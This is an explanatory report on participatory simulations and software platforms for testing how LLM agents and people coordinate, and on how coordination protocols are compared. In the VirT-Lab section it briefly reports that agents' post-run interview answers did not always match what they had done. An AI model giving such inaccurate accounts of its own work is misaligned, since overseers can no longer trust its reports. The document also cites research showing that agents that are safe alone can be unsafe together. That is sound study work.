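# Participatory simulation for testing how AI agents and people coordinate

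## What a participatory simulation is

A participatory simulation is a simulated setting in which people control some of the actors, or help design the setting, while software controls the rest. In Gridlock, a classroom example from NetLogo's *HubNet Guide*, each student controls one traffic light in a simulated city, and the class tries to keep the traffic moving. Teachers and management trainers have used the method since the 1960s for systems whose behaviour depends on the combined effect of many separate decisions, such as traffic, supply chains and fisheries. Researchers can now put AI agents into such settings and watch how they coordinate with one another and with people.

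### Environments, agents and protocols

A simulation starts from a description of a situation and changes it step by step according to rules. The simulated setting is called the environment, and a participant is any person or program that acts in it. The environment consists of its state, the actions it allows, what each participant can see, and the rules by which actions change the state. In Gridlock, the state is the position of every car and the colour of every light. A student's only possible action is to switch a light. A projector shows the whole city to everyone, and the rules determine how the cars move.

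An agent-based model is a simulation with many programmed participants that each act on local or incomplete information. Berland and Rand (2009), in *Participatory Simulation as a Tool for Agent-Based Simulation*, use an ant colony as an example. A modeller writes behaviours for workers and for the queen, generates hundreds of ants from them, and lets the ants collect, distribute and eat food. The way food spreads through the colony results from the ants' separate actions and isn't itself programmed. If people control some of the ants, the model becomes a participatory simulation. Gridlock allows any mix of people and programmed agents. On its grid of five streets by five, 25 students can each run one traffic light, and with a smaller class the software runs the rest.

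Current AI agents are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from a great deal of text to produce text. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an LLM agent as an LLM running in a loop in which it plans a step towards its task, acts through the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. Surrounding software translates the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into input. Unlike a programmed ant, an LLM agent has no rule that its programmer can look up to find out what it will do when, for example, it finds food. Its behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and everything that has entered its input during the run, so researchers rely heavily on the trace, the record of every observation, message and action.

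A coordination protocol is the set of rules for who may tell whom what, in which order, and how participants reach a joint decision. In Gridlock, a class might agree that the top row of lights turns green together and that each lower row follows a few seconds after the one above it. Under a different protocol in the same environment, the class might agree to send no messages and let each student favour whichever street has the longer queue.

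### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Participants can fail to act together because they do not know what the others will do, or because they know and have a reason not to go along. Two tables with invented figures show the difference. Each cell gives participant A's payoff first, then participant B's.

In a coordination problem, participants do well only if their choices fit together. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and each must keep to its own left or right.

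| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **A keeps right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two robots can go left or right, as long as both choose the same side. If A expects B to keep left, A should keep left too. They can solve the problem with a single message ("I am going left") or with a habit they already share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best-known analysis of such habits is David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which explains them as solutions to recurring problems of this kind.

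In a social dilemma, each participant does better by not contributing, but if nobody contributes, everyone is worse off than if everyone had. Suppose two delivery firms share a map of road closures. Either firm can pay 3 to keep it up to date, and each payment is worth 2 to each firm.

| | B pays | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 2 by holding back and only 1 by paying. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by paying. Holding back is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both hold back and get 0 when they could each have got 1 by paying. A promise from B to pay does little here, because it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. For both to pay, something has to change those payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of future dealings with the same partner.

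FishBanks, a 1986 role-playing game in which groups manage competing fishing companies, has the second structure. A company contributes by leaving fish in the water and holds back by leaving fewer. Many real situations combine the two structures, because people who all want a common plan may each prefer a different one. The remedy for a group of agents that "failed to coordinate" therefore depends on which table they faced, since better communication is a plausible remedy for the robots but a weak one for the firms.

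### From the classroom to AI research

The oldest participatory simulation known to Wilensky and Stroup (*Learning through Participatory Simulations*, 1999) is the Beer Game, which Jay Forrester's group at MIT developed in the early 1960s. Players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and producer of beer, and pass their orders along on paper. Each player tries to act rationally in their own position, but together they create costly inventory problems that nobody intended. Wilensky and Stroup think that Diehl, who built simulation software for managers, may have been the first to use the term "participatory simulation", in 1990.

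Wilensky and Stroup complained that a role-play left only a discussion behind. A teacher could not replay it, rerun it with a changed assumption, or analyse it statistically. Their solution was HubNet, a network that connected students' graphing calculators to a central computer. Each student controlled one element of a system, and the central computer displayed the combined result. Students could afterwards write their strategies as rules for the computer to run without them.

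*Networked Gridlock* (Wilensky and Stroup, 2000) describes a lesson in which the mayor of a simulated city asks the class to improve its traffic. At first the city has no lights and the program does not register when two cars occupy the same spot, so it wrongly shows a high average speed and almost no waiting time. When the teacher turns on crashes, there is soon one at every intersection and traffic stops. Putting lights at every intersection ends the crashes but produces long queues. The class then tries different protocols for the lights. Staggering the green lights row by row improves the flow. Students also often invent a "traffic cop" rule, in which each light lets the busier direction go. The rule seems sensible, but Wilensky and Stroup report that it has "significant counter-intuitive consequences" for the city.

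Their aim was teaching, which shaped what they meant by "simulation". The Participatory Simulations Project, which they led, states that the word does not imply fidelity to the real world. In one of its activities, each student receives a point on a graph and moves it until its y-value is twice its x-value, and a straight line appears on the classroom screen. The exercise is worth doing in a mathematics lesson whether or not it resembles anything else. But someone who wants to draw conclusions about actual roads also needs validation, a check of the simulation's results against something known about the real setting.

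Ten years after HubNet, Berland and Rand argued that participatory simulation had more to offer AI researchers than the researchers had noticed. They concede that an optimised program would run Gridlock's traffic lights better than any class, but a class provides a record of how people behave. They expect such records, and the experience of taking part, to lead to more robust models, findings that are easier to understand, and agents that are simpler to design. Their paper argues for these benefits but reports no experiment.

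The unreliability that critics object to in people makes them useful for testing whether a model is robust. Modellers often add randomness to their agents to see whether a result survives irregular behaviour. People provide more realistic irregularity, because they pursue their own interests and their surprises rarely follow a standard random distribution. A model that holds up with people in it therefore seems to have passed a harder test, but it matters who the people are, since a traffic model that works with 25 schoolchildren may still fail with 25 commuters.

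Berland and Rand argue that an untrained observer can follow an account of what individual ants do, whereas even experts find equations hard to parse and trained statisticians misread statistics. Taking part also helps, because people learn more readily from material they can act on. Wilensky and Stroup's lessons offer some support. When a point landed off the line, classmates worked out what its owner must have done ("he must have just switched his y and his x"). These classroom observations had no comparison group, and because they cover only people who took part, they don't show whether someone who only reads the results also understands them better.

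A modeller who wants a particular result from a whole group has to guess the right rule for each member, which is difficult because a small change to one rule often has large effects elsewhere. Berland and Rand propose letting people find the behaviour that produces the result, then extracting the rules from a record of what they did. For the extraction, they mention support vector machines, which learn to sort cases into classes, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. Some participatory simulations get the rules more directly by asking participants to write their strategy as code or draw it as a diagram.

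LLM agents have changed this last calculation more than the other two. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) presents VirT-Lab. The user describes a team and its task in ordinary language, LLM agents act out the scenario, and the system returns logs, performance statistics and a post-simulation interview. Nobody has to write rules for the agents or extract them from recorded play. VirT-Lab also avoids the expense of human participants, which Berland and Rand considered the most serious objection. However, such a run provides no new evidence about people on its own.

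### Players, subjects and co-designers

People can enter a participatory simulation in three capacities, and each suits a different question.

As players, people control an actor. A designer can learn from their runs whether a person can manage the role with the information and time the environment allows, and what can happen to the whole system when people try. The students in Gridlock found that traffic lights that prevent crashes can also cause congestion across a city. A single class can show that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs.

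When people take part as subjects, a researcher controls the conditions and measures how much a given change affects their behaviour. For example, a study might test whether groups keep traffic moving better when they can send messages, or whether people behave differently when a partner is a program. Researchers began to test the second question early on by mixing people and software agents in one game. Such studies require many groups, random assignment, and an environment that stays the same apart from the change under study. Each group usually counts as one observation, because 25 people at 25 connected traffic lights together produce a single traffic pattern.

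As co-designers, people help decide which roles, actions and rules the environment should contain. Stakeholders, the people who will use, run or be affected by whatever the simulation informs, are often best placed to judge whether it represents the right problem. Role-playing games about water, land and other shared resources have long involved them in this way. Some of Gridlock's students came close to co-design when they proposed "smart cars" that would avoid collisions without traffic lights, a kind of actor the original city lacked.

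One person can do all three in an afternoon, but the answers then need to be kept separate. Someone who helped write a rule knows what it is supposed to achieve, so they are a poor subject for a test of it. A smooth run by volunteers also doesn't mean that residents of a real city would accept the rules.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

The traffic cop rule suggests that agents that work well alone may not work well as a group, so testing each one alone is not enough, even though it would take far fewer resources. Letting the longer queue go seems sound at a single intersection. In a grid, the cars that one light releases become the queue at the next, so each light faces conditions that depend on what the other lights do and that no test of a single light includes.

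Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, show the same result with LLM agents and no people. Their game is the corridor problem with more options. Two of 24 agents, drawn at random, each pick one of ten letters as a name. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they do not. Each agent has a record of its last five rounds but is not told that a larger group exists. With most of the models tested, the whole population had settled on one name by round 15. Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten were equally good.

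For two of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, populations favoured particular names even though individual agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first round, before they had any history. The researchers found how this happened by using a simpler version with two names, M and Q. Agents' choices showed no significant bias in the first two rounds. By the third round, agents had different histories, and they did not treat mirror-image histories alike. After one pair of failures, an agent chose M with a probability of 0.848, but after the same failures with the letters exchanged, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. Asymmetries like this made M more common, so agents succeeded with M more often and more of them kept choosing it.

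In the two-name game, a tester could have found this by feeding invented histories to one agent. With ten names, each remembered round has 100 possible combinations of the agent's choice and its partner's, so five rounds have ten billion possible histories. The group's interaction determines which of those histories occur. The models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so their preferences for particular letters matter little now, but the mechanism requires only that agents respond to a past that their partners helped create. People do this too, which is a reason to test mixed groups as groups, though it doesn't imply that they will show the same biases.

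*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves formally that two agents can each be safe in isolation, meaning safe on every input when run alone, and still be unsafe together. It constructs a pair in which one agent never makes a request and the other halts on every input when alone. The example is artificial and leaves open how often ordinary agents combine so badly, but it shows that we cannot infer in general that a system is safe because its parts are. Official advice has moved in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells organisations that deploy several agents to test for behaviour that emerges between them, even if each has passed its own evaluation. There is still little experience from real use. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building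 systems of connected agents.

The opposite mistake is to blame interaction for every failure in a group. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems of several LLM agents, distinguishes failures that would occur without interaction, failures that interaction makes worse, failures that appear only through interaction, and failures of properties that exist only among several parties. To separate the first two, a researcher needs a matched run with a single party. Of 21 surveyed works that evaluated at least one of those two effects, six made such a comparison. Where no meaningful single-party version exists, the survey recommends keeping the group intact and varying the relation under study, for instance by changing which agents can message which others.

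## How the environments are built

Researchers can specify an environment like Gridlock as a partially observable stochastic game, in which a participant may see only part of the state and chance can affect what happens next.

### The formal model

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents CoGrid, a library for building simulated worlds on a square grid, and a tool that turns these worlds into online experiments. CoGrid includes a search-and-rescue game in which two rescuers search a map for victims. They need a pickaxe to clear rubble, a key to open doors and a medical kit to treat yellow victims. They can save a red victim only if both act at the same time.

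| Part of the model | Symbol | In the rescue game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1, …, n | Two rescuers |
| States | S | Every possible arrangement of rescuers, victims, rubble, doors and tools |
| Actions | Aᵢ | What rescuer i can do: turn, move, pick up or drop, operate an object, wait |
| Observations | Oᵢ | Everything rescuer i could possibly see |
| Observation rule | Ωᵢ(s) | What rescuer i does see when the state is s |
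| Transition rule | T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) | The probability that state s turns into s′ when the rescuers take actions a₁ to aₙ |
| Rewards | Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) | The points rescuer i gets for that step |

A participant's strategy is a rule that picks an action based on everything the participant has observed so far. A good strategy collects a high total reward over the run, but the total also depends on the other participants, because T takes everyone's actions together as input. McDonald and Gonzalez call their environments partially observable Markov decision processes, the usual name for this model with only one participant. The name for several participants fits better because CoGrid gives each agent its own observations and rewards.

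The two robots in the corridor and the two delivery firms fit this model as single-step games. Both games have the same number of participants and actions, and only R makes the first a coordination problem and the second a social dilemma. The model also covers messages, which are actions that change what another participant observes and nothing else. A coordination protocol limits who may send messages and when, so a researcher can change the protocol and keep the rest of the game the same.

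R affects each kind of participant differently. It directly shapes an agent trained by reinforcement learning (a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward). An LLM agent usually takes its goal from its instructions, and a person responds to instructions, payment and whatever else they care about. In McDonald and Gonzalez's online cooking game, people received $1.50 plus a bonus of $0.03 for each dish delivered, capped at $1.50. If the payment, the instructions and the training reward favour different behaviour, members of a mixed team may pursue different goals and coordinate poorly for reasons unrelated to their skill.

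### One time step

Suppose a person and a trained agent are standing on either side of a red victim. At the start of the step, CoGrid gives the agent a list of numbers computed from features the designer has chosen, such as what the agent is carrying. The person sees a picture of the map in a browser. The two may have different information about the same state, so a designer who wants to compare human and artificial partners has to check that neither has an unintended advantage.

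Both then choose an action. The person presses a key, which the software translates into one of the permitted actions, and the agent's program returns its choice. If the person presses nothing, the software can enter "wait" for them. The environment then applies the transition rule to the two actions together. If both act on the victim, the victim is saved. If the agent acts while the person is still turning round, the victim stays where they are and the agent wastes a step.

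The reward function uses the two actions and the states before and after the step to calculate one number for each participant. The software then logs the step. By default, the Multi-User Gymnasium stores whatever information the environment returns at each step, and a researcher can add records when a run starts or ends, or when somebody joins or leaves. The next observations come from the new state.

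The log of a failed rescue should show whether the person didn't see the victim, saw the victim but chose to do something else, or pressed the right key too late. It therefore needs to include observations and the timing of key presses as well as states and actions. For an LLM agent, the log should include the complete text the agent received before each action and its reply.

### Coded rules

In CoGrid, a programmer writes the transition rule as ordinary code. Its cooking game is a copy of Overcooked, in which two players fetch onions, cook soup and deliver it. The code gives a player the delivery reward only if they use the pick-up-or-drop action while holding onion soup and facing the delivery zone.

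With coded rules, a properly written environment produces the same result every time it runs with the same starting state, actions and random seed (the number that fixes all the simulated chance events). A researcher comparing two protocols can therefore give both the same sequence of chance events. Coded rules are also fast, which matters because reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts. On one consumer graphics card, CoGrid ran 1,024 copies of the cooking game in parallel at a combined 5.6 million steps per second.

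The weakness is that nothing can happen unless somebody has programmed it. A rescuer might want to wedge a door open with the pickaxe, or shout to the victim to crawl towards the exit, but the game has no such actions. This seriously limits research on coordination, since people who work together often improvise. A mistake in the code also affects every run in the same way, so repeating the experiment won't reveal it. For example, Gridlock without crashes produced the wrong average speeds in every run.

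### A language model as referee

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind. Its method comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what they want to do and a game master decides what happens. In Concordia, an agent that runs on a language model writes its intended action as a sentence, such as "Alex makes breakfast", and the game master, a separate program also built around a language model, works out the result.

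Each agent has a long-term memory of everything it has experienced, which soon becomes too long to give to the language model all at once. Several components each retrieve the memories relevant to one topic, such as the agent's plans or finances, and summarise them in a few sentences. The model receives these summaries and is asked what the agent would do next. Many Concordia agents also first answer questions about what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are and what such a person would do there.

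The game master then writes an event statement, a sentence that fixes what has actually happened. The formula for this is

eₜ ~ p( · | f(zₜ), aₜ)

where aₜ is the attempted action, zₜ is the game master's current description of the world, f turns that description into input for the model, and p is the model's probability distribution over possible texts. The symbol ~ means that the event eₜ is drawn at random from that distribution. Concordia adds the event to the game master's memory, updates the description of the world, and sends an observation to each agent that would have noticed the event. The transition rule T still exists, but nobody has written it down. It consists of whatever the model tends to produce when it reads this description and this action.

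An experimenter can make quantities such as money, votes or the stock of fish in a lake "grounded variables". The game master records their values and checks whether actions are compatible with them, which Vezhnevets and colleagues consider its most important responsibility. If Alice has five coins and tries to buy something for eight, the game master can reject the purchase and tell her so.

The referee can handle actions that no designer foresaw, such as wedging a door open with a pickaxe, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about doors and tools. For the same reason, a designer can set up a town election or a dispute over damaged property without programming the whole town.

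But the result of an action may now vary between runs that are otherwise identical, so one protocol may do better than another because the referee happened to be more lenient in those runs. A builder can estimate this variation by giving the referee the same recorded situations and actions many times and counting how often the result changes. Errors can also spread, because once an event statement wrongly says that the door is open, it becomes part of the memory from which the referee produces later events. And since the referee judges a description, an agent that describes its plan in convincing detail may get a better outcome than one that states the same plan briefly, which would favour protocols that make agents write more.

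Vezhnevets and colleagues raise further problems that also apply to the agents. Language models are often sensitive to exact wording, so the team recommends running an experiment with many versions of the details that should not affect the result. The models' training data also includes many papers about famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-person social dilemma, and a model that recognises the game may repeat what those papers say. Many researchers therefore change the game's story but keep its payoffs, though it is hard to be sure that the model no longer recognises it.

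### Combining code and a referee

Designers can combine methods within one environment. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) describes a later version of Concordia in which designers assemble the game master from interchangeable components, each of which can combine ordinary code with calls to a language model. The game master can be free to invent events, restricted to a fixed set of programmed outcomes, or anything in between.

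The right balance between code and the model depends on the purpose. Their paper distinguishes users who want to compare AI systems, users who want a good story and users who want a realistic model of social life. A referee that bends the rules at a dramatic moment may be fine for someone who wants a good story, but it would ruin a comparison of protocols. It therefore seems best to code whatever the outcome measure depends on and leave the rest to the model. In a fishing game, for example, code should count the fish, while the referee can handle a quarrel in the harbour.

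Designers can also reduce the referee's freedom by restricting the actions agents can take. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a study of how language models simulate reasoning about other minds, uses Concordia in this way. Agents choose their actions from multiple-choice lists, and an extra component determines whether and how each action affects other agents. Every run offers the same options, which makes runs easier to compare, but the agents lose much of the freedom to improvise that was a reason to use a language model as referee.

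The designer also has to decide when participants act. Concordia can have all of them act at once, make them take turns, or let each act at any time, as users of social media do. This choice can remove the problem that a researcher wants to study. If the two robots in the corridor choose at the same time, each has to predict what the other will do. If they take turns and the second can see what the first chose, the second only has to pick the matching side.

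### Connecting people in real time

A person in a fast game expects a key press to have a visible effect almost at once. To achieve this, McDonald and Gonzalez rely on using the same environment for training and for the experiment. CoGrid's code can run on a graphics card, fast enough for large-scale training, or in a slower form that works in a web browser. A researcher can train an agent on the graphics card and let people play with it in the browser without programming the game twice. The Multi-User Gymnasium also accepts games built with other software if they follow one of two common standards for connecting agents to environments. It supplies the rest of the experiment, including instructions, a waiting room, partner matching and questionnaires.

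Most earlier platforms for such experiments keep the environment on a central server. At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts about 33 milliseconds. Suppose a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the server and Ana's computer, and 100 milliseconds between the server and Ben's.

1. Ana and Ben press a key at the same moment. Ana's input reaches the server after 50 milliseconds.
2. The server needs both actions to compute the next state, so it has to wait another 50 milliseconds for Ben's.
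3. The server computes the new state and sends it back. Ana sees the effect of her key press 150 milliseconds after she made it, and Ben sees his after 200.
4. Ben can respond to the new state only once he has received it. If the server waits for his response at every step, the game manages five steps per second when it should manage 30.

One participant's slow connection can slow the game for a partner whose connection is good. This is annoying, and it matters in a study of coordination because the partner may mistake the delay for hesitation or carelessness.

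Running the environment in the browser removes the delay for a single player, because key presses no longer have to cross a network. With two players, each browser runs its own copy of the game, and the copies must agree. If each copy waits for the other player's input before moving on, the delay returns. The Multi-User Gymnasium therefore uses rollback, a technique developed for online fighting games.

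1. Both browsers start from the same state with the same random seed.
2. Ana's browser applies her key press immediately and sends it to Ben's browser.
3. Ben's input for the same frame has not arrived yet, so Ana's browser assumes that he is repeating his last known action. If he was walking right, he keeps walking right on her screen.
4. When Ben's real input arrives, Ana's browser compares it with the assumption. If they match, the game simply continues.
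5. If they differ, the browser goes back to the last state for which it knew both players' inputs. It recomputes the frames since then with the correct inputs, without displaying them, and shows the corrected present.

Suppose Ben stops at frame 10 and the message takes three frames to reach Ana. Her browser shows him still walking during frames 10, 11 and 12. At frame 13 it recomputes those frames, and Ben jumps back to where he stopped. People usually hold a key down for many frames, so the assumption that they will repeat their last action is often right, and most frames need no correction.

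Rollback makes the two copies agree again, but it cannot undo what Ana has seen. If she turned left at frame 12 to avoid Ben, she was reacting to a movement that the corrected history doesn't contain, so an analyst might mistake her turn for a failure to coordinate. A study of how people react to each other should therefore record what each screen displayed as well as the corrected states.

Rollback also requires an environment that can save and restore its state and that always produces the same result from the same inputs and seed. A language-model referee would be a poor fit, since the two browsers could receive different rulings and each ruling would probably take longer than a frame. McDonald and Gonzalez explain rollback but ran their own human experiments from a server, so they did not test how well it works in an actual study. Their tool has no chat function, so partners can communicate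 only through their actions in the game. This rules out any protocol that depends on messages.

### Groups that talk

Deliberate Lab is designed for experiments that consist mostly of conversation. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (*Deliberate Lab*, 2025) describe it as a platform where researchers can set up live group experiments without programming. It can run from a server because a delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters in a written conversation. The difficulties are getting a group of strangers through a procedure together and keeping software from dominating the discussion.

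An experiment on the platform is a sequence of stages, such as instructions, a group chat, a survey, an election or a payment. In one study, 1,000 people in groups of four discussed a survival problem and elected a leader. The leader then answered a set of questions, and the group's pay depended on the answers. In half the groups, members could see one another's gender, while in the other half they appeared as anonymous animals. The psychologist who ran the study estimated that programming it elsewhere would have taken at least two to three months.

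The people who go through the stages together form a cohort. They share a chat and can see the results of their joint decisions, but they cannot access other cohorts. Participants often begin in a common lobby, where they read the instructions and answer comprehension questions. The researcher then sorts them into cohorts, for example so that each contains people with opposing views, or groups whoever is online at the same time.

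LLM agents can join a cohort as participants with a described personality, or they can act as mediators. A mediator belongs to one stage and has a task there, such as keeping a discussion polite or advising one person in private. Early agents replied to almost every message, so the developers made each agent fill in a field stating whether it should respond. They also had to tell agents to ignore the meaning of pseudonyms, because agents tended to make puns on names like "Anonymous Bear".

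The agents' speed was harder to manage. At first, if several agents wanted to speak, the platform picked one at random. When faster models became available, agents answered before people could finish typing and took over the conversation. Qian and colleagues added a words-per-minute limit, which delays each message as if someone were typing it. They later used the same setting to help decide which agent speaks next, so that faster agents speak more often. Typing speed is therefore part of the coordination protocol, and researchers should report it. Two studies with the same model and instructions could reach different conclusions about how much an agent influences a group because one let it type twice as fast.

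One person leaving can spoil a whole group's data. The platform shows the researcher who is connected and who has fallen behind. The researcher can send an attention check, move someone to another cohort, or remove an unresponsive person and bring in a replacement. In the platform's first 12 months, researchers removed participants 393 times and sent 527 attention checks, of which participants passed 395. These tools keep experiments running, but they also change what an experiment measures. A replacement hasn't had the same conversation as the others. And if people are more likely to leave when an unpleasant agent is in the chat, the groups that remain will make that agent look better than it was. A study should therefore report departures separately for each condition.

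During those 12 months, which began in October 2024, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments, and the platform registered 9,195 participants. The participant figure counts entries, so it may include some people more than once, and it is a poor measure of experience with mixed groups. More detailed records cover 222 experiments from the most recent six months. Nobody joined 74% of them, which suggests that most were trials of the set-up, and 39% included language models as participants or mediators. The election study with 1,000 people included no AI. In a second large study, 300 people bargained in groups of three, and each person had a private AI assistant.

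Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their agents only respond to messages and don't start conversations. The platform also supports only text. It would suit a test of how a group should talk before reaching a decision, but a test in which people must move and talk at the same time would need a custom-built stage or a different platform.

### Scenarios for people who do not program

In VirT-Lab, people are co-designers and not players. They describe the scenario, watch the run and question the agents afterwards.

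In VirT-Lab, the leader of a rescue service might write that two searchers must find two missing people in a six-room building. The system prompts the user for missing details, suggests additions that the user can accept or reject, and generates a map, the objects on it and a team of agents. The user can then change each agent's role, personality and past experience. A language model turns the description into a short program that checks at every time step whether the team has reached its goal. This program is worth reviewing closely, because if it defines success incorrectly, every run will be scored by the wrong standard.

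During a run, each agent receives a description of its surroundings and decides whether to act, talk or do nothing. A language model judges whether a proposed action is possible. If not, the agent chooses again. Otherwise, the action goes into a queue with a start time and a duration, and ordinary code carries it out. The language model therefore has less power than Concordia's game master, because it can wrongly allow or forbid an action but does not determine the action's consequences.

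Almutairi and colleagues tested how much each part of the system contributes. A team had to bring 35 victims to a hospital within 2,000 time steps, and each version of the system ran three times.

| Version of VirT-Lab | Victims rescued, on average | Time steps needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 35 | 731 |
| Without communication | 35 | 718 |
| Without memory | 35 | 1,062 |
| Without the event queue, so that agents act in rotation | 20.7 | Limit reached |
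| Without directions to other rooms | 14 | Limit reached |

Almutairi and colleagues found that teams that could not communicate did just as well as teams that could, and they conclude that communication was not critical in such a simple search. The task would therefore be useless for comparing ways of communicating, which a builder can find out in advance by running it without communication. The directions to other rooms, which are part of the environment, mattered far more. Someone who saw only the complete system's score could easily think the agents had worked as a team, when the software had made teamwork unnecessary.

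The main practical drawback is speed. Runs with five agents on highly complex maps took 12 hours on average, or about 25 seconds for each of roughly 1,700 time steps, much of it spent waiting for a language model. The system used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may be faster, but not by enough to match CoGrid's millions of steps per second.

Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions, and four of them had to simplify their scenarios because the runs took too long. Several liked being able to test an idea without writing code. On a five-point scale, the five novices rated their trust in the system 3.9 on average, whereas the three experts rated it 2.6. These groups are too small to prove much, but the experts reasonably complained that they couldn't see what information went to the language model or how it produced the results. One participant also noticed that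 the agents' answers in the interviews did not always match what they had done. The log is a better source than the interviews for finding out why a team failed, and the interviews can at most suggest where to look.

A scenario that is easy to build may not produce realistic behavior. In *VIRT-LAB*, Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues (2025) compared 20 simulated runs with records of human rescue teams. The agents expressed agreement far more often than the people did and almost never acknowledged what teammates said. The agents had also been given average traits and outcomes from the real participants, so the similarities between the simulated and human teams are weaker evidence of realism than they would be without that information.

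### The platforms compared

No platform here combines fast movement, free conversation and a referee for unforeseen actions. The table separates the group sizes developers say their platforms can handle from those in their own tests or examples, because the two often differ.

| Platform | People | AI agents | Timing | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGrid with the Multi-User Gymnasium | Any number by design; one or two per game in the developers' studies | Any number by design; one partner per person in those studies | Real time, in small steps | States and actions at each step, plus whatever the researcher adds |
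| Deliberate Lab | Any number by design; groups of three or four in the two largest studies described | Any number by design, as participants or mediators | Live chat; other stages at each person's pace or with the group | Messages, survey answers, votes, settings and participant data |
| Concordia | None in its basic design, where software plays every role | From two to thousands by design | Simultaneous, in turns or at any time | Events in the game master's memory and the values of grounded variables |
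| VirT-Lab | None as players; a user sets up the run, watches and asks questions | Two to five in the developers' tests | Time steps, with actions of different lengths | The full state at each step, actions with the agents' stated reasons, and conversations |

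## How coordination protocols are compared

Researchers test which of two coordination protocols works better by running the same task under both and comparing the results. This comparison is hard to keep fair because a team that gets a new protocol often gets more information with it. AI agents play every role in the experiments below, so the results may not apply to groups that include people.

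### What stays fixed and what changes

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) treats the protocol as a layer separate from the agents and the information they can obtain. The paper specifies a protocol in seven parts. The table applies these to a simple protocol in which three agents estimate the probability of an event.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
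|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who takes part, and what each receives and returns | Three agents each receive the question and return a probability |
| Topology | Who can message whom | No agent can message another |
| Authority | Who decides what | No agent can overrule another |
| Timing | When agents act | All three answer at the same time |
| Aggregation | How several answers become one | Software takes the average |
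| Stopping rule | When the run ends | After one answer from each agent |
| Failure handling | What happens if no usable answer arrives | Software enters 0.5 |

Once researchers have written a protocol down like this, they can try to change one part and keep the rest, but some parts depend on each other. For example, letting the three agents read one another's estimates changes nothing if each has already given its only answer, so a new topology here also requires a new stopping rule. If the results then differ, researchers can't attribute the difference to either change alone.

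The information available to each team needs the most care in a comparison. Ao and colleagues (2026) argue that if two teams differ in both structure and available information, nobody can tell which caused a difference in results. For example, a team with a planner may beat a single agent because its members ran more web searches, and the single agent might have done as well with the same search results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov rely on this argument, so they use the same model, settings, tools, questions and maximum reply length for every protocol and change only the part of the instructions that describes an agent's role.

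Some studies let the total amount of text vary, because a protocol that passes an answer through three stages needs more of it, and they report how much each protocol used next to its score. A researcher could instead give every protocol the same text limit. This would suit an organisation with a fixed amount to spend, but it could stop some protocols before they finish.

Both protocols get the same set of tasks, so that neither has an easier set. The simulation also has to run several times with each protocol, because an LLM agent may respond differently to the same input.

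### Measuring results and costs

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The share of agents, or of runs, that end with a correct result | How close the wrong answers were |
| Partial score | Credit for an answer that is partly or nearly right | Why the answer was not fully right |
| Coordination cost | 1 minus the team's success rate divided by that of a single agent with all the information | Tasks that no single agent could handle |
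| Messages sent | The number of messages in a run | How many agents read each message |
| Communication density | Messages sent, divided by the number of sender–receiver pairs, n(n − 1) for n agents | How long the messages are |
| Rounds | How many times the agents get a turn | How much work each turn involves |
| Tokens | The word fragments that models read and write | Reading, if a study counts only writing |
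| Time | Seconds from start to finish | Whether the protocol or the software caused a delay |

If a single agent with all the data solves 80% of the tasks and a team solves 40%, the coordination cost is 1 − 40/80, or 50%, because the team solves half as many tasks as the single agent.

Two protocols that run on different software may differ greatly in speed for reasons that have nothing to do with coordination. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, sent the question "What is 2+2?" to the same model through several agent platforms. The median answer took 0.5 seconds without a platform and 30.6 seconds through Concordia, the library that uses a language model as referee. A minimal program they built with the same basic structure, but with coded rules in place of the referee, also took 0.5 seconds.

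### How many messages a protocol needs

Suppose each of n agents has a report that all the others need. If each agent messages the other n − 1 once, the total is n(n − 1) messages. If one agent instead acts as coordinator, receiving a report from each of the others and replying to each, the total is 2(n − 1).

| Protocol | Sent, 10 agents | Read, 10 agents | Sent, 100 agents | Read, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
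| Everyone messages everyone | 90 | 90 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Everyone broadcasts once | 10 | 90 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Through a coordinator and back | 18 | 18 | 198 | 198 |

With 100 agents, broadcasting cuts the number of messages sent from 9,900 to 100, but 99 agents still have to read each one, which takes time and costs money when the agents are LLMs. If each message is 100 tokens long, the team reads 990,000 tokens per round. That number rises if the agents receive the whole conversation again every round, because by the fifth round each agent has read the first round's messages five times.

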